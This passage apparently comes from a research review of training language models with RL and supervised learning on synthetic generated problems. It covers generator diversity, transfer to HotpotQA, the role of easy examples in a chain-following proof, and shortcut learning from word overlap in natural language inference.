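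Using more generators helped more than using more problems. With the total fixed at about 16,000 problems, models trained on 400 generators scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 generators and 71.2% for 25. A model benefits less from exploiting one generator's regularities when it must also earn rewards from hundreds of others, but more generators also teach more skills, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Models scored about 75% on the same benchmark whether programs checked or computed the answers used for rewards, but 68.8% when Claude had worked out the answers in words. All three versions scored about the same on the harder benchmark.

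In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to tasks less like the training problems. One of their four generators creates fictional people and relationships, an article about each person, and questions like "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The others produce arithmetic stories, family trees, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. After RL on problems from any one generator, small models did better at combining facts from real articles, mostly from Wikipedia. Since the generated worlds are fictional, the models can't have learned the answers to the real-world questions from them.

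Kabra and colleagues also trained two models on the arithmetic stories in two ways, using either the correct worked solutions as targets or RL with a reward for the final answer. HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the answer's words match the reference.

| Model and test | Before training | Worked solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, arithmetic stories (%) | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
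| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic stories (%) | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With worked solutions, the smaller model scored higher on the generator's own problems but lower on real questions. In-distribution accuracy was again a poor guide to transfer, even though the model had broad pre-training.

RL might have taught the models only to put their answers in the right format. To check, Kabra and colleagues rewarded format and ignored content. This left Qwen3-0.6B at 0.38 on HotpotQA, so format doesn't explain most of its improvement to 0.48. Qwen3-1.7B rose to 0.64 from format training alone, close to the 0.67 it reached after RL on arithmetic. They conclude that format training doesn't help the Qwen3 models, but it may account for much of the larger model's gain on this benchmark. The written reasoning is better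 evidence that RL taught more than format. As RL on generated problems continued, Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning on real questions contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward covered only the final answer.

### Why easy examples matter

The generators in both studies mix easy and hard problems, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that RL can depend on this mix. In its task, the input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and gives a starting point. The model moves from point to point and earns a reward if it stops at the end of the chain that contains the starting point. A problem is easy if the starting point is near that end.

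The theorems cover a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward but sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose a share c of the training problems start within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order

n²/(cε²),

every step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting points farther away than any in training. The proof also requires that the remaining problems all be hard, a condition that experiments suggest is unnecessary. If instead every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began for any training time shorter than

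ε²e^(κn),

where κ is positive and doesn't depend on n. So without easy problems, the training time needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The untrained model almost always jumps at some point on a long route. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries no information about its other steps. If it jumps with probability 10% at each step, only 0.5% of 50-step routes have no jump, compared with 81% of two-step routes. The reward on two-step routes therefore favours moving forward.

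The same pattern appeared in a pre-trained language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained to solve systems of arithmetic equations. When trained only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. Training on difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and training on difficulties 1 to 10 raised it to 91.6%. The results were similar for a model whose only earlier training was on worked solutions to easier problems of this kind. So broad pre-training didn't remove the dependence on the generator's distribution, although here the model failed to learn the task rather than learning a shortcut.

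### Synthetic data and a known shortcut

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied a known shortcut in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, "implies" is usually right, but "the judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "the clerk thanked the judge". The HANS test set contains many cases where this shortcut fails.

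Zhang and Pavlick trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to classify sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard dataset, and another to generate new pairs. The second copy received the label first and wrote sentences to match. This was backward generation, but the labels weren't guaranteed to be right. They then trained the classifier further on the generated pairs, expecting its accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS.

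This happened clearly for only one of six starting points, a classifier that had already trained on 20,000 original pairs. The classifier with the most earlier training also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most settings, generated pairs helped somewhat less or did somewhat more harm on HANS than original pairs, but they did not consistently make the model less robust.

The published counts help explain why. Word overlap was about twice as common in the generated pairs but hardly a better clue to the label. Among pairs with complete overlap, about 90% were labeled "implies" in the original data and 92% in the generated data. The generator had barely strengthened the shortcut, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a generator does strengthen one.

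In a second experiment, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that every "implies" example had complete overlap and no other example did. Despite its broad pre-training, the model learned to use overlap as a shortcut, and its accuracy on the HANS traps fell toward zero as training continued.

### What broad pre-training might change

There are still good reasons to expect pre-trained models to be partly protected from learning shortcuts. A network with random weights has to find a rule from the generated data alone, and a shortcut may be the first one it finds. A pre-trained model may already have a general method that fits the same data, which leaves little error for a shortcut to remove. RL could add to this protection because it strengthens methods the model already uses in its own attempts, instead of training it to imitate a generator's solutions.

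The maze experiments give some evidence that pre-training helps a model solve problems from a generator it wasn't trained on. After training on correct traces from one generator, the pre-trained Qwen3-8B solved almost all the long-corridor mazes from another, while a transformer trained from scratch solved about half. But Qwen was about 20 times larger and its traces were in English, so pre-training may not fully explain the difference. The kind of pre-training matters too, since pre-training on English-to-Romanian translation barely narrowed the gap between forward and backward integration.

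The gains from RL on other benchmarks show that something useful carried over, such as careful step-by-step work, but they don't rule out that the model relies on a regularity of its generator when it solves the generator's own problems. Checking for this requires a cross-generator test. For the questions about fictional people, a second program could write the articles and questions differently while keeping the same relationships and number of steps.

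A researcher could measure the effect of pre-training by training two copies of one network on the same generated data, one pre-trained and one starting from random weights, and varying how reliable the shortcut is. Zhang and Pavlick's data cover two levels of reliability for a pre-trained model, one where word overlap predicts the label about 92% of the time and one where it always does. Testing both copies across the range between those levels would show how reliable a shortcut has to be before pre-training stops helping.
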